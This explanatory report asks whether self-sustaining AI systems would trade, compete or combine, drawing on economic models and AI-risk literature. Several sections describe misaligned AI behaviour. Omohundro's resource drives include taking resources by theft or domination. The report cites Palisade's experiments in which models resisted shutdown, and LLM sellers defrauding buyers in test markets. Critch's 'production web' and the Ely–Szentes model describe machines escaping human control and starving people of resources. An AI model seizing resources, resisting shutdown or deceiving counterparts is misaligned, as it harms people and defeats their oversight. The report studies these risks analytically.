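# Whether advanced AI systems would form an economy, and how they would compete in it

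## The question and the concepts it needs

Economists, philosophers and AI researchers disagree about whether advanced AI systems operating without people would form an economy. Such systems might own things, trade them and compete on price, roughly as people and firms do. They might also fight over what they need, or combine until only one remains. The debate concerns AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue goals by acting over many steps, not only by answering questions. Some AI agents already buy and negotiate on behalf of people. Nobody has yet seen AI systems that could keep going without people, so claims about them rest mostly on economic theory and arguments about goal-seeking machines, along with a few small, recent experiments.

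In a hypothetical case, system A runs data centres beside a hydroelectric dam, and system B runs a factory that makes computer chips. No human works at either site, owns it or buys what it produces. A has more electricity than it can use, but its chips are wearing out. B has a warehouse full of chips but too little electricity to keep its machines running. These facts alone don't determine what happens next. A could offer power in exchange for chips, or send robots to take them. The two could put everything under one plan and stop being separate systems in any useful sense. Or B could give A the chips and ask for nothing, if it cared about what A is doing.

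### Economy, exchange, market, price and property

In rich human societies these five things arrive together, and it is easy to assume that they must. They come apart quite readily.

An economy is a set of agents that produce, allocate and exchange scarce resources. Much production and allocation can happen without exchange, as when parents cook dinner for their children. In *Rational agents have universal drives*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2013) argues that a rational system should shift resources among its parts until a little more would add the same amount to its goal in any of them. Suppose A and B have pooled their affairs and have 100 megawatts to divide between a factory and data centres, with no buying or selling. Power in the factory is worth 20 times the square root of its megawatts, and power in the data centres is worth 10 times the square root of theirs. An even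 split yields about 212 units of value. Giving the factory 80 megawatts and the data centres 20 yields about 224, the most possible, because one more megawatt would then add roughly 1.1 units in either place.

Exchange is a transfer that each side accepts because it prefers what it gets to what it gives. A price is the rate at which one thing exchanges for another, and it does not require money. If one AI system trades a chip for 8 megawatt-hours of electricity, the price of the chip is 8 megawatt-hours. Barter is difficult for people partly because 100 goods form 4,950 pairs, each with its own rate to remember, whereas with a common money there are only 100 prices. An AI system could easily keep track of 4,950 rates, but it would still have to find a partner that has what it wants and will accept what it offers.

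A market requires rivals to turn to, so two parties alone can have exchange and a price without having a market. Suppose A would trade at most 12 megawatt-hours for a chip, and B, a chipmaker, would accept anything above 5. Any rate in between leaves both better off, and they can settle on one only by bargaining. If a second chipmaker is willing to sell at 6, it can offer 8 when B asks for 9, and the two can keep undercutting each other until the price is near 6.

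A property right is a claim to a resource that others respect, or that someone can make them respect. Possession is only holding the resource. If AI system B keeps its chips only because its robots guard the door, and no one would object or act if system A got past them, then B possesses the chips but has no property right to them. A property right can also exist without possession, as when someone's car is stolen but they still own it.

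How far exchange depends on property is contested. In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) argue that voluntary trade presumes property, contract and agency law (the law on acting for someone else), and that AI agents lack even the registered identity that people and firms need to use a court. Their point is strongest when one side delivers before the other. An AI system that sends power today in exchange for chips next month needs some reason to expect the chips. An immediate swap requires much less assurance, because each side can keep its goods until the other hands theirs over.

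### What would be scarce, and why an AI system would want it

A resource is scarce when agents want more of it than there is. Trained software barely qualifies, since copying it costs little, but the resources needed to run it are scarce. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* lists time, space, matter and free energy (energy that can do work) as resources that serve almost any goal. For A and B, that means electricity, chips, the metals and chemicals that go into chips, and sites with cooling and a power line. Time is on the list because idle computing time can't be recovered. Omohundro also notes that a system that gets a resource sooner can use it for longer and keep others from using it.

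Omohundro also gave the standard explanation of why an AI system would want more resources than it has, first in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007). His later version uses the example of a robot that cares only about winning as many chess games as possible against good players. More computing power would improve its play, and money would pay for books and tutors. Neither is part of the robot's goal, but both raise the number of games it can expect to win, so a rational robot will try to get them. The same reasoning works for nearly any other goal. Omohundro calls the resulting tendencies "drives" and says they will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them.

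He adds that where others already hold the resources, systems will be motivated to take them by "trade, manipulation, theft, domination, or murder". He gives a reason for systems to acquire resources, but not for choosing one of these methods over another. That choice has to depend on each method's drawbacks for the system, and the chess robot's goal does not treat murder in itself as a drawback.

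Benson-Tilsen and Soares later found the argument compelling but mainly philosophical, and set out to give it a formal model in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that an agent will not necessarily pursue resources just because they would help it reach a goal, since agents have several goals at once. Money would help him with many things, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. He says the conclusion that AI systems would disempower humanity requires a further, much stronger claim about how far they would go. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the argument but doubts that it predicts much, because often nobody can tell which of an agent's options gives it more power without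 knowing its goals. He thinks it predicts better for agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power.

Thorstad's objection works well against the strong claim but much less well against the weak claim, which is enough to raise the question about A and B. A system that wants to keep running needs electricity and replacement parts, and sometimes another system will have them. Thorstad himself says that he very much hopes to be paid every month. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) see the need for resources as a reason for optimism, because a court that can confiscate the money, energy and computing power an AI agent needs can influence what the agent does.

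### Three settings

People who argue about AI economies often have different situations in mind, which vary in how much the AI systems still depend on humans.

Today, AI agents trade on behalf of human owners. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) describes a hypothetical case in which two personal assistants try to book the same holiday lodging. One gives way in return for a payment from the other, which it can spend on a request its user cares about more. The assistants exchange at a price, but they do so to satisfy their users' wants. The legal scholar Shruti Rajagopalan, in an abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), observes that agents already transact without a human approving each step at the time and without legal status of their own.

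Tomašev and colleagues classify agent economies in two ways. An agent economy is intentional if someone designs it, or emergent if it grows as people adopt the technology. It is also more or less permeable, depending on how much it and the human economy affect each other. They think the world is heading towards an emergent and highly permeable agent economy, which in practice would mean AI agents taking part in the ordinary economy. They worry about contagion, and cite as a precedent the "flash crash" of 2010, in which, by Hadfield and Koh's figures, about $1 trillion vanished in 15 minutes and automated trading probably made the crash worse. They suggest guardrails and perhaps a separate currency for agents, but they also say that a fully impermeable agent economy would be useless.

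Permeability is how closely an agent economy connects with the human one. A completely sealed agent economy would presumably be useless to people, but if the agents could handle their own energy supply and repairs, they might still trade with each other and each get what it wanted. The distinction between permeable and impermeable economies was not designed to answer whether an agent economy could survive without the human one.

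Firms that AI systems run, but that humans still own or buy from, are a step further from human control. Arbel and colleagues propose the "A-corp", a legal type of company that could own property, sign contracts and go to court in its own name. Identifiable humans would own it, and AI systems would manage it, using a secure digital certificate to authorize each act. Windfall Trust's *AI Rights for Human Flourishing* proposes property and contract rights for AGIs themselves (artificial general intelligences, systems able to do the work of human employees across the economy). Under either proposal, AI systems might compete fiercely with one another, but under human law and in an economy that still has human customers.

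A and B differ from both cases because they are self-sustaining, meaning they can obtain energy, hardware and repairs without human labour or human customers. No such system exists, although researchers have begun to imitate parts of the situation. In the experiments in *AI Agent Economics* (2026), agents needed energy to keep running and were not instructed to behave economically, but they still produced and exchanged things and sometimes supported one another temporarily. These results may not carry over to A and B, because humans built the environment and, as Hadfield and Koh point out, the language models behind most current agents were trained on text that includes economics textbooks.

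### How many systems are there?

Calling A and B "two systems" was a simplification, because it can be unclear how many actors a group of AI agents contains. Arbel and colleagues tell a story in which someone asks an AI agent to speed up the home internet connection. The agent launches seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model and brings in a cluster of cheap open-source agents. The original and its copies might count as eighteen agents or as one. The others might be separate agents, or more like tools the first agent uses.

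The article then lists why the count is hard. A copy may include only a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), or also its instructions, or the entire conversation so far. Parts of an agent can be replaced one at a time until nothing original is left. Some instances last for minutes and others for years. Outsiders have to infer goals from behaviour, but two instances can behave alike while pursuing different goals.

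One could count machines instead, but *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) points out that one piece of hardware may run several separate models. *When Should We Protect AI?* (2026) counts running instances, while allowing that instances which share information might form a larger whole. That rule may be reasonable for the paper's own question, which is what AI systems might deserve moral protection. But the instance is the wrong unit for economics, because a thousand instances with a single aim are not trading when they pass electricity among themselves.

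Arbel and colleagues look for coherent sets of goals. The rest of this report uses a similar rule and treats AI systems as separate when their goals can conflict, meaning that one would welcome some possible division of resources that the other would not.

By this rule, sharing weights does not determine whether two copies are rivals. If two identical copies have the goal that somebody should prove a certain theorem, neither has any reason to care which of them gets the last megawatt. They become rivals for it if each has the goal of proving the theorem itself. Philosophers call this kind of goal indexical, because it refers to the agent that holds it. There is a little evidence on whether current models' goals are indexical. The research group Palisade found that models which already resisted being shut down resisted more when told in the prompt that no other copy of them existed. Arbel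 and colleagues take this as a sign that some models extend their self-concern to their copies. They may be right, but in the same experiments one model also resisted less when the prompt referred to shutting down "the machine" instead of "yourself", which suggests that wording alone can have a large effect.

The rule is hard to apply to copies of a system. Omohundro expects even copies with the same goal to protect themselves individually, because each is surer of its own commitment to that goal than of the others'. Copies can also diverge, and they may be unable to tell when one system has become two.

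### One power or several

Before AI agents were doing much, philosophers and economists framed the question as how many powers there would be at the top. In *What is a Singleton?* (2005), the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the word singleton for a single decision-making body at the highest level, with no rival able to oppose it. He thought it more likely than not that life originating on Earth would eventually form one. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* took up the alternative, a multipolar outcome, in which several AI systems hold power and none can overrule the rest.

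A singleton could be a single machine, but Bostrom's examples also include a democratic world republic, and he says that a singleton could contain a huge variety of independent agents pursuing their own goals. It could even arise without a central body, if every sufficiently advanced agent came to hold the same values. The counting rule would treat those agents as one system too, provided that their shared values left them nothing to quarrel over. A world republic could have a busy economy, with its central body protecting everyone's property. So even if a singleton is likely, it doesn't follow that AI systems would not trade.

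On the other side, *Superintelligence 17*, a set of notes from an online reading group on Bostrom's book, names the economist Robin Hanson as perhaps the loudest proponent of the view that multipolar outcomes are more likely. Hanson is best known in this debate for describing an economy of copied minds that compete for work. He also built a model of a different kind of competition, which Bostrom cites, in which colonists without a singleton to restrain them race through space and use up resources they might have shared.

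According to the reading group's summary of Bostrom's multipolar chapter, the forecasts about wages and wealth apply only to a world with strong protection of property rights. A and B start without this protection and would have to get it from somewhere.

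## Whether an economy can run without human consumers

A shoe factory goes out of business if nobody can afford shoes. One might naturally conclude from this that an economy without human buyers would be pointless or would stop. Kotlikoff, in *Are We Missing the Real Danger from AI?*, asks what happens when no one can afford to buy what robots produce.

Korinek and Juelfs (2022), in *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work*, think the objection that an economy cannot run without human consumers is a fallacy. They accept that someone or something has to demand whatever the economy produces. But people without wages could still buy things with income from capital or land, or with government benefits. Demand also need not come from people, because machines can produce inputs for other machines. Such an economy would have to retool, for example by replacing farms with data centers, but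 they say no economic law makes this impossible.

The point about income from capital answers Kotlikoff's question, but it doesn't apply to A and B, the self-sustaining dam and chip factory, because they have no human owners to receive income. Their economy works only if machines can keep producing for each other without human consumers.

### Goods made from goods

In 1937, John von Neumann worked out the mathematics of an economy that runs without human consumers. In *A Model of General Economic Equilibrium*, goods are produced "in the first place from each other", so two goods may each be used to make the other. People appear only as inputs that production uses up. Their food counts as an input too, and all income beyond the necessities of life goes back into production. Peskin (2019), in *Economic Growth and Price Equilibrium*, identifies the lack of any distinction between producers and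 consumers as a distinctive feature of the model. In Peskin's version, periods of production alternate with market days, when goods change hands and prices form.

Suppose an economy has only two goods, chips and energy. Making one chip uses up 0.2 chips and 0.6 units of energy. Making one unit of energy uses up 0.4 chips and 0.4 units of energy. The economy starts with 200 chips and 300 units of energy and uses all of them in production.

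| Process | Chips used up | Energy used up | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making chips | 50 | 150 | 250 chips |
| Making energy | 150 | 150 | 375 units of energy |
| Total | 200 | 300 | |

Both stocks have grown by 25% and are still in the ratio 2 to 3, so the economy can do the same again next period. If it had instead started with 250 of each, it could have used everything up only by making 625 units of energy and no chips, and would then have been unable to make anything. To keep growing in proportion, it would have had to leave about 83 chips idle. In von Neumann's model, a good in surplus has a price of zero.

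Prices can exist even when nobody's tastes are involved. They follow from the costs of production and the condition that every process in use earns the same return. Suppose that a chip sold for 2 and a unit of energy for 1. A chip would then cost 1 to make, while a unit of energy would cost 1.2. Producers would want to make chips rather than energy, so energy would run short and its price would rise. If energy instead sold for twice as much as chips, chipmaking would lose money. The two processes earn the same return only when the prices are equal. Each product then costs 0.8 to make and sells for 1, a return of 25%.

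When all income goes back into production, the value of the economy grows at the rate that production earns, so the return equals the growth rate. HET Website's *Von Neumann System* derives this equality for the model in general and calls it the Golden Rule. The prices, however, are equal only because of the numbers chosen. If a chip needed 1.2 units of energy instead of 0.6, it would sell for 1.5 units of energy, and the economy would only just replace what it used up. If a chip needed more energy than that, the economy would shrink. For larger lists of goods, QuantEcon's *Von Neumann Growth Model (and a Generalization)* shows how to find the growth rate, interest rate, quantities and prices by linear programming.

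Balinski and Young (1974), in *Interpreting von Neumann model prices as marginal values*, interpret the price of a good as roughly how much growth the economy loses when someone consumes a little more of it. Suppose someone takes 10 chips and 15 units of energy from the output in the table for a use other than production. The remaining 240 chips and 360 units of energy are only 20% more than the economy started with. Production still returns 25%, but one-fifth of the profit went to consumption. In general, growth equals the interest rate times the share of profit that owners reinvest (HET Website).

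So an economy that produces only in order to produce more is coherent, and it has prices. But von Neumann's model assumes that owners reinvest, without explaining why they would. If the owners of the chips and energy let them pile up unused, the economy would stall, much as the original objection predicts. For AI systems, one possible motive to reinvest is the drive to acquire resources that Omohundro describes.

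The prices could also exist without trade, since a single system that ran both the dam and the chip factory could use the same figures to plan production.

### Machines with upkeep

Growth of 25% a period would make the economy about 5 billion times larger after 100 periods. Such growth can't last long on a planet with a fixed amount of land and sunlight, but von Neumann assumed unlimited natural resources. The economist Anton Korinek restored the limit and also changed what counts as a member of the economy.

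Economists usually treat people as agents and machines as objects. They call it consumption when people use up goods and investment when machines do. Korinek (2019), in *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents (AIAs)*, drops the distinction and describes both as "entities". An entity supplies work and uses up resources to maintain or improve itself or to multiply. Its behaviour can be described as if it had preferences, whether or not it has any. The number of entities follows the rule N′ = G(x)N, where N is the number now, N′ the number next period, and x the resources that each one gets. If x exactly covers upkeep, G is 1 and the population is stable. If x is lower, the population shrinks.

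This is a very broad way of describing things, which Korinek applies to horses, governments and corporations as well as computers. He also uses it to divide American spending in 2018, counting $13.9 trillion of consumption as absorbed by humans and $3.6 trillion of investment as absorbed by machines. He thinks the machine figure is much too low, because firms record most spending of this kind as a running cost. But it is too high in another way, because the national accounts also count new houses, which people live in, as investment.

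The framework is more useful for asking who ends up with the resources. *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus* (Korinek, 2018) describes a simple economy in which people and machines do the same kind of work and share a fixed supply of land or energy. In an example with invented numbers, output is the square root of land times work, and there are 100 units of land. A person does 1 unit of work and a machine does 6, and each needs 1 unit of output per period for upkeep.

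With no machines, the population settles at 100 people, whose output exactly covers their upkeep. If people own the land and machines get only their upkeep, the same land can support 180 people and 120 machines, so people are better off with the machines. If the machines get everything, there are 600 machines and no people. One extra person in that economy would add about 0.08 units of output but need 1 unit to stay alive.

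All three economies work, in that output covers upkeep and everything produced is sold. The second and third use the same technology and differ in who gets the income from the land. Korinek notes that one could equally well describe the machines in the second economy as property or as "emancipated but broke". Whether machines would let humans keep the land depends on who enforces ownership, which he takes as given in his equations.

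In *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy*, another talk from 2018, Korinek concludes that an economy of machines, by machines and for machines is possible. His model supports this conclusion, but it assumes that machines can do all the work that people do, including making and maintaining machines, so it isn't evidence that they can. The machines in the model are all alike, so they don't trade with one another.

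In his model, human wages and the human population fall towards zero if machine productivity keeps rising, with three exceptions. People could keep all the income from land and other fixed resources, as in the economy with 180 people. The resources needed to make human goods could be useless to machines. Or human labour could remain essential for something that machines cannot do without.

### Machines that build machines

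Nobody is likely to set up a machine economy on purpose, but two quite different accounts describe how one could grow out of the present economy.

*Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) starts with competitive firms that use machines to make consumer goods and more machines. The supply of electricity is fixed. Machines last one period, so each must on average make one replacement. A machine's software determines how many new machines it builds before it turns to consumer goods, and the software copies itself onto each new machine. People can't change the software, but they control the electricity. Ely and Szentes call this a best case for humans because they can unplug the machines.

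As an invented example, suppose that there are 100 units of electricity, and that a machine with e units makes 4e/(1+e) units of output. Consumers get the most goods when there are 100 machines. Each machine then uses 1 unit of electricity and makes 2 units of output, one replacement machine and one consumer good. Now suppose a copying error produces a variant that makes 1.1 machines and 0.9 consumer goods. Would the variant spread?

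If buyers can read the software perfectly, the variant need not spread. In the equilibrium that Ely and Szentes construct, machines like it sell for nothing. A firm that ran one would get 0.9 units of consumer goods and some worthless copies, but would pay for electricity worth 1 unit. It would lose money, so it leaves the machine switched off. Their theorem shows that such protective prices can exist, not that they must. If the variant sold for the same price as a normal machine, it would spread even though buyers could identify it.

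If buyers can't tell the machines apart, the variant gets the same price and electricity as the others, and its numbers grow by 10% a period. Variants that make even more copies then outgrow it. The only stable outcome in the example is 300 machines sharing the electricity, each making one replacement and no consumer goods.

Most real buyers would have partial information about the machines. Ely and Szentes let buyers see, with some error, how many machines each machine has built. Their main result is that human consumption still goes to zero, however small the error is. This happens because a variant that makes slightly more copies than normal has a small advantage, but its chance of being detected is much smaller.

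The result depends on how the errors are distributed. Suppose the count is off by at most 0.2, and buyers scrap every copy whose record couldn't have come from a normal machine. Buyers detect a variant that makes 1.01 copies only when the error is above 0.19. If errors become steadily rarer towards the limit, this happens about once in 800 times, and the variant still grows by roughly 0.9% a period. But if all errors up to the limit are equally likely, it happens once in 40 times, and the variant shrinks by about 1.5% a period. Ely and Szentes assume errors of the first kind, by requiring the probability to fall smoothly to zero at the limit. That assumption is reasonable, but the mathematics doesn't support the phrase "even the slightest departure from perfect transparency" for every kind of error.

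The assumption that people can't change the software matters more. Firms today can wipe a machine and install something else. The model fits better if the tendency to make extra copies is spread through a large trained system so that nobody can find it, and if every replacement comes from the same source.

### Companies that supply each other

In the other account, the competitors are companies. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) describes ways humanity could die out because of AI without any single person or machine being the cause. One of its stories is about a "production web", which Critch and Russell (2023) retell and analyze in *TASRA*.

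The scenario begins with software that helps managers and then proves able to replace them. Companies that automate more can make deals faster and sell more cheaply, and those that keep people fall behind. For a while nearly everybody benefits, because goods get cheaper and many of those who lose their jobs get generous severance pay. The automated companies increasingly prefer to deal with one another, because human negotiators are slower. Eventually companies in materials, real estate, construction, utilities and freight, plus a new kind of robotic manufacturer, can supply everything the group needs, so they no longer have to sell to people, although they still do. By the time the companies' boards realise that something is wrong, human life depends on this web of companies and nobody can safely shut it down. The companies go on to use up farmland, drinking water and even oxygen.

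*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) extends the scenario to include governments. Countries offer tax breaks to attract automated companies, which bring in revenue without needing schools or hospitals, and a country that tries to regulate them loses out to its neighbours.

An obvious objection is that the companies have shareholders. A fully automated firm that did what its shareholders wanted could belong to the web, trade at machine speed, produce as efficiently as any other firm, and still pay its owners a dividend. On this view, the trouble in the story comes from companies with the wrong goals, which is a familiar problem, and the web itself adds little. The companies in Critch and Russell's story do have the wrong goals, since they pursue a vague mixture of profit, size, market share and status learned from human executives.

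The best reply is that competition might favour such companies. In the chip and energy economy, a firm that reinvests everything grows by 25% a period, and a firm that pays out one-fifth of its profit grows by 20%. If they start at the same size, the firm that pays nothing out is nearly eight times larger after 50 periods. The slower firm's shareholders don't necessarily end up with nothing, because their firm has also grown enormously and has paid them dividends throughout. They lose out only if the larger firm can use its size against them, by outbidding them for something scarce or by ignoring their property rights.

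Neither account requires an AI system that wants to escape from people. Ely and Szentes's account requires only copying errors and buyers who can't see them. Critch's requires competition and some slowness by owners and governments. It also requires the web to be physically complete, as does any account that ends with systems like A and B.

### What still needs people

The production web includes manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything, given the right materials, a site, electricity and a few 3D printers to get started. The scenario depends heavily on these manufacturers, but no 3D printer can make the processor that controls it, at least not one nearly as good as those that AI systems run on.

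Chipmaking is less automated than it looks. In an advanced chip factory, overhead vehicles carry silicon wafers between machines and software schedules the work, but people install the machines, track down faults and replace worn parts. Much of the human work also happens outside the factory. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the finest patterns on chips, and its engineers travel to customers' factories to install and service them. ASML needs specialised mirrors and lasers from other companies, which in turn depend on chemical plants, refineries and mines. B would have to include all of this or be able to buy it from someone else.

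Power is easier, at least for a while. Hydroelectric and solar plants can run for long periods with few people on site, and A's dam might well outlast its chips. But people still replace transformers, overhaul turbines and mend power lines after storms. Repair in general is hard to automate because faults turn up in awkward places and are rarely alike. Repair robots also break down and need repairs themselves.

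Korinek and Juelfs wrote in 2022 that people were still essential for irregular manual work and for higher-level thinking. Their claim about thinking is already out of date, but their claim about manual work has held up better, and it matters most for jobs like repairing a broken turbine at a dam.

An economy that is 99% automated can be very productive and still be unable to survive without people. If each chip in von Neumann's economy also needs 0.01 hours of a human technician's time, and technicians supply 100 hours a period, the economy can never make more than 10,000 chips a period. Starting from 250 chips and growing by 25% a period, it reaches that limit in about 17 periods. If the technicians leave, it makes no chips at all.

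But machines wouldn't have to take over every job in today's supply chain. Von Neumann's model allows for several ways of making the same good, and A and B might choose a less efficient one that needed no people. For example, they could use older, cruder chips. In the earlier arithmetic, the economy could still grow by about 10% a period if chips took 50% more energy to make, and it would just break even if they took twice as much. So A and B would need a complete set of processes that at least replaced what it used up, even if it was much less efficient than a modern factory. Nobody has demonstrated such a set, and it is hard to say how far away one is, because people have had little reason to design industries that need no people at all.

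Cost could also keep people at work for some time after machines were able to replace them. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) gives conditions under which every firm would use only machines. The machines must cost no more than human workers, and they must be more capable than any combination of human skills. A team whose members are good at different things can outperform a machine that is better than any one of them. A repair crew with an electrician, a welder and a crane operator might be such a team.

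One of Korinek's exceptions was that people survive in his model if machines can't do without their labour, but this wouldn't necessarily protect most people. Korinek and Juelfs imagine an economy that needs one worker to press the on-switch every morning. Human labour is essential there, yet an additional worker adds less than it costs to keep a person alive. Similarly, if an economy needed a few thousand technicians, that would be a strong reason to look after them, but not everyone else.

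### Whether it would be worth anything

If A and B did close all the gaps, their economy could grow, with prices and a positive rate of interest, and still do no good to anyone. Critch and Russell point out that closed loops of production and consumption without people already exist in nature. An algal bloom, which nobody thinks of as prosperity, takes in sunlight and materials from the sea and makes more algae, sometimes poisoning swimmers as a side effect.

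The machine-only outcome in Ely and Szentes's model is a similar case. They measure prices in consumer goods, and in that outcome machines and electricity both have a price of zero, although the economy uses all of its electricity and has three times as many machines as before. Their machines have no goals either, only a number that sets how many copies to make.

A machine economy could have a purpose if some of its systems wanted something other than growth. Suppose system A wants to prove theorems. The energy it uses on proofs is then consumption in the economist's sense, just as if a person had used it to heat a swimming pool, and A's economy produces something A wants. Whether this matters morally depends on whether anything can go well or badly for A, which economics can't settle. Korinek's entities, for example, absorb resources whether or not they are conscious.

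A rival that used no resources on proofs would grow faster than A, unless A put off its own proofs. If A reinvested everything for 50 periods, it would grow as fast as the rival and then have about 70,000 times its original resources to use on proofs. Waiting makes sense only if A can expect to keep what it has accumulated, and if it eventually starts proving theorems.

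## What AI systems would gain by trading with each other

The machines in Korinek's model are all alike, so they have nothing to sell each other. Producers that differ can usually gain from trade, even if one is worse at everything.

Suppose now that A and B can each make both chips and energy. In a day, A can make 10 chips, 10 units of energy, or a mixture such as 5 of each. B can make 2 chips or 6 units of energy. A is better at making both, but it can still gain by trading with B.

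But A gives up 1 unit of energy to make one more chip, while B gives up 3. Both therefore gain if A sells chips to B at any price between 1 and 3 units of energy. Economists say that A has a comparative advantage in chips, because it gives up less energy than B does to make one, and that B has a comparative advantage in energy.

| | A's chips | A's energy | B's chips | B's energy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
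| Each splits its day evenly | 5 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 6 chips, 8 energy |
| B makes only energy, A mostly chips | 7 | 3 | 0 | 6 | 7 chips, 9 energy |
| B buys 1.5 chips for 3 energy | 5.5 | 6 | 1.5 | 3 | 7 chips, 9 energy |

The two systems together make one more chip and one more unit of energy by specialising, without new machines or better methods. After the swap, both have more than they started with.

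Each chip that A makes in B's place saves 2 units of energy, and the price determines how they split the saving. At 1.1 units of energy per chip, B gets nearly all of it, and at 2.9 units, A does. Econlib's *AI and Comparative Advantage* points out that the principle of comparative advantage doesn't determine how the two sides divide the benefits.

David Ricardo worked out the theory of comparative advantage two centuries ago, using the example of England and Portugal trading cloth and wine. *A Case for Specialisation in Non-Human Entities* (2025) notes that the producers in his example were already countries rather than people.

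### What the example takes for granted

A and B gain in this way only if four conditions hold. They must differ in how much of one good each gives up to produce another. Each must be able to keep its goods until it hands them over, and keep what it gets in return. Trading must use fewer resources than it saves. And neither can have another way to get the same goods that uses fewer resources than trading.

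If B could make 6 chips or 6 units of energy, it would still be worse than A at both, but A and B would each give up 1 unit of energy per chip, so they would gain nothing by trading. Today's AI models look a little like this. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* compares how models rank on 17 tests and finds a median correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean identical rankings. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, one general factor accounts for about half the variation in scores. A second, much smaller factor separates models that are good at acting over many steps from models that are better at maths and vision, and most of the remaining variation looks like noise.

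These figures are only weak evidence against trade. Test scores don't measure output per day, and relative costs can differ even when one model beats another on every test. The scores also cover only the models, while the cost of a chip depends on factories and mines too.

Secure possession matters because one side often has to deliver first. B gives A 2 units of energy for a chip that B could have made with 3. If B hands over the energy first and the chip arrives less than two-thirds of the time, B would do better to make its own. Specialising also makes B dependent on A, since B may not be able to restart its own chip production quickly if A stops delivering.

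AI systems can send each other messages at almost no cost, but they can still bargain badly. In *Who Should Know What?*, Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) gave two copies of the same model different stocks of two resources and different private values for them. They told each copy to maximise its own gain and let the pair exchange up to eight messages. When each copy knew which resource the other valued more, but not by how much, copies of GPT-6 Sol achieved 98% of the possible gains and copies of GPT-6 Luna achieved 69%.

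Telling the agents each other's exact values helped some models and hurt others. GPT-6 Luna's share rose to 79%, while GPT-6 Sol's fell to 91%, as its copies made more counteroffers for a larger part of a smaller total. In auctions with three buyers and three sellers, the same information cut Grok 4.7's gains from 97% to 62%, because buyers offered less than sellers asked.

Trading is harder still when the buyer can't judge what it needs, as with car repairs. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) tested language models in such markets. When the models traded repeatedly, sellers got away with widespread fraud, apparently because buyers looked mostly at the price. The models were also much less successful at establishing cooperation than people in earlier one-shot experiments. B could be in a similar position if it bought repairs from A. But the sellers ran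 on GPT-5.1, and newer models may do better.

The fourth condition matters because trading and leaving each other alone might not be the systems' only options. Any price between 1 and 3 is better for both than no trade, but if A could easily seize B's power plant, it would get the energy and keep its chips. So the gains from trade don't show that A would do better by trading than by taking. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* similarly argues that trade between people and a superintelligence would benefit both only under certain conditions, which probably wouldn't hold.

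B might also have a peaceful way to get cheaper chips, which is to learn to make them as A does.

### If B can copy A's methods

The best reason to doubt that advanced AI systems would trade much is probably that they could copy each other's skills. A country that wants another country's industrial skills usually has to spend years training people, while an AI system might only have to copy a file. If system A is good at making chips because of its software, system B can run the same software. Once both give up the same amount of energy to make each chip, they have no reason to trade chips for energy.

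The economist Paul Samuelson used a standard model of trade to show how one country's progress can eliminate another's gains from trade. His *Where Ricardo and Mill Rebut and Confirm Arguments of Mainstream Economists* (2004) describes a case in which the United States and China together make 125 units of each of two goods without trade, and 200 of each with it. Trade doubles both countries' incomes. China then becomes much better at making the good it had been importing, by imitation or its own ingenuity, until its relative costs match those of the United States. Trade stops, and the United States loses everything it had gained from it. China's income doubles again, although it is still poorer per head than the United States.

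Even partial copying could end the trade. Suppose copying some of A's methods lets B make 4 chips a day instead of 2. B would then give up 1.5 units of energy for each chip it makes, so buying one from A would save it only half a unit instead of 2. If arranging the deal and delivering the chip takes 1 unit, the purchase would no longer be worthwhile.

AI companies apparently copy one another's skills already. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three rival laboratories of extracting skills from its Claude models through more than 16 million exchanges. The laboratories didn't need Claude's weights, because they could train their own models on its answers. Anthropic says this method takes a fraction of the time and cost of developing the skills independently. It also says the laboratories targeted what sets Claude apart, and that one of them redirected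 nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. Anthropic is an interested party, but Just Security reports that OpenAI and Google have described similar attempts.

Catching up doesn't always reduce the gains from trade. *The Global Welfare Impact of China* (Di Giovanni, Levchenko and Zhang, 2012) simulated 75 countries and compared two ways China's productivity might grow. Most other countries gained roughly ten times as much when China improved fastest in the sectors where it had been relatively weak, which is the opposite of what Samuelson's example suggests. With many trading partners, a country can become more like one of them and still differ from the rest. But this is less reassuring if AI systems all copy one another's best methods, because then no system with different methods is left to trade with.

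### What copying leaves

An AI system can copy another's software but not its natural resources, so two systems running identical programs could still gain from trade. If one is beside a river and the other is on top of a copper deposit, power will be cheaper for the first and copper for the second. In *Agent based simulations visualize Adam Smith's invisible hand* (2015), simulated agents needed both food and minerals. Specialised farmers and miners who traded with each other lived much longer on average than agents that could do both jobs. This advantage disappeared when resources were the same everywhere.

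*The AI Economist* (2020) describes a similar division of labour among agents that learned to earn income in a simulated world. Agents with little skill at building houses gathered materials and sold them to more skilled builders. The agents specialised partly because they started in different places and partly because they had different skills. If they could have copied each other's skills, only their starting places would have led them to specialise.

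Specialised hardware is another obstacle. A's instructions for making chips are of limited use to B without A's clean rooms and machine tools. B could build its own, but the difference could last for years.

A could also keep its methods secret, and Samuelson's example shows why it would want to. Anthropic's defences against copying include software that looks for suspicious patterns of use, stricter checks on new accounts, and changes meant to make Claude's answers less useful for training. Secrecy would be easier for A if it sold only chips, because chips reveal less about how they are made than a model's answers reveal about how to produce more of them. A could instead sell B the methods if B offered more than A expected to earn from selling chips, though that might be the last trade between them.

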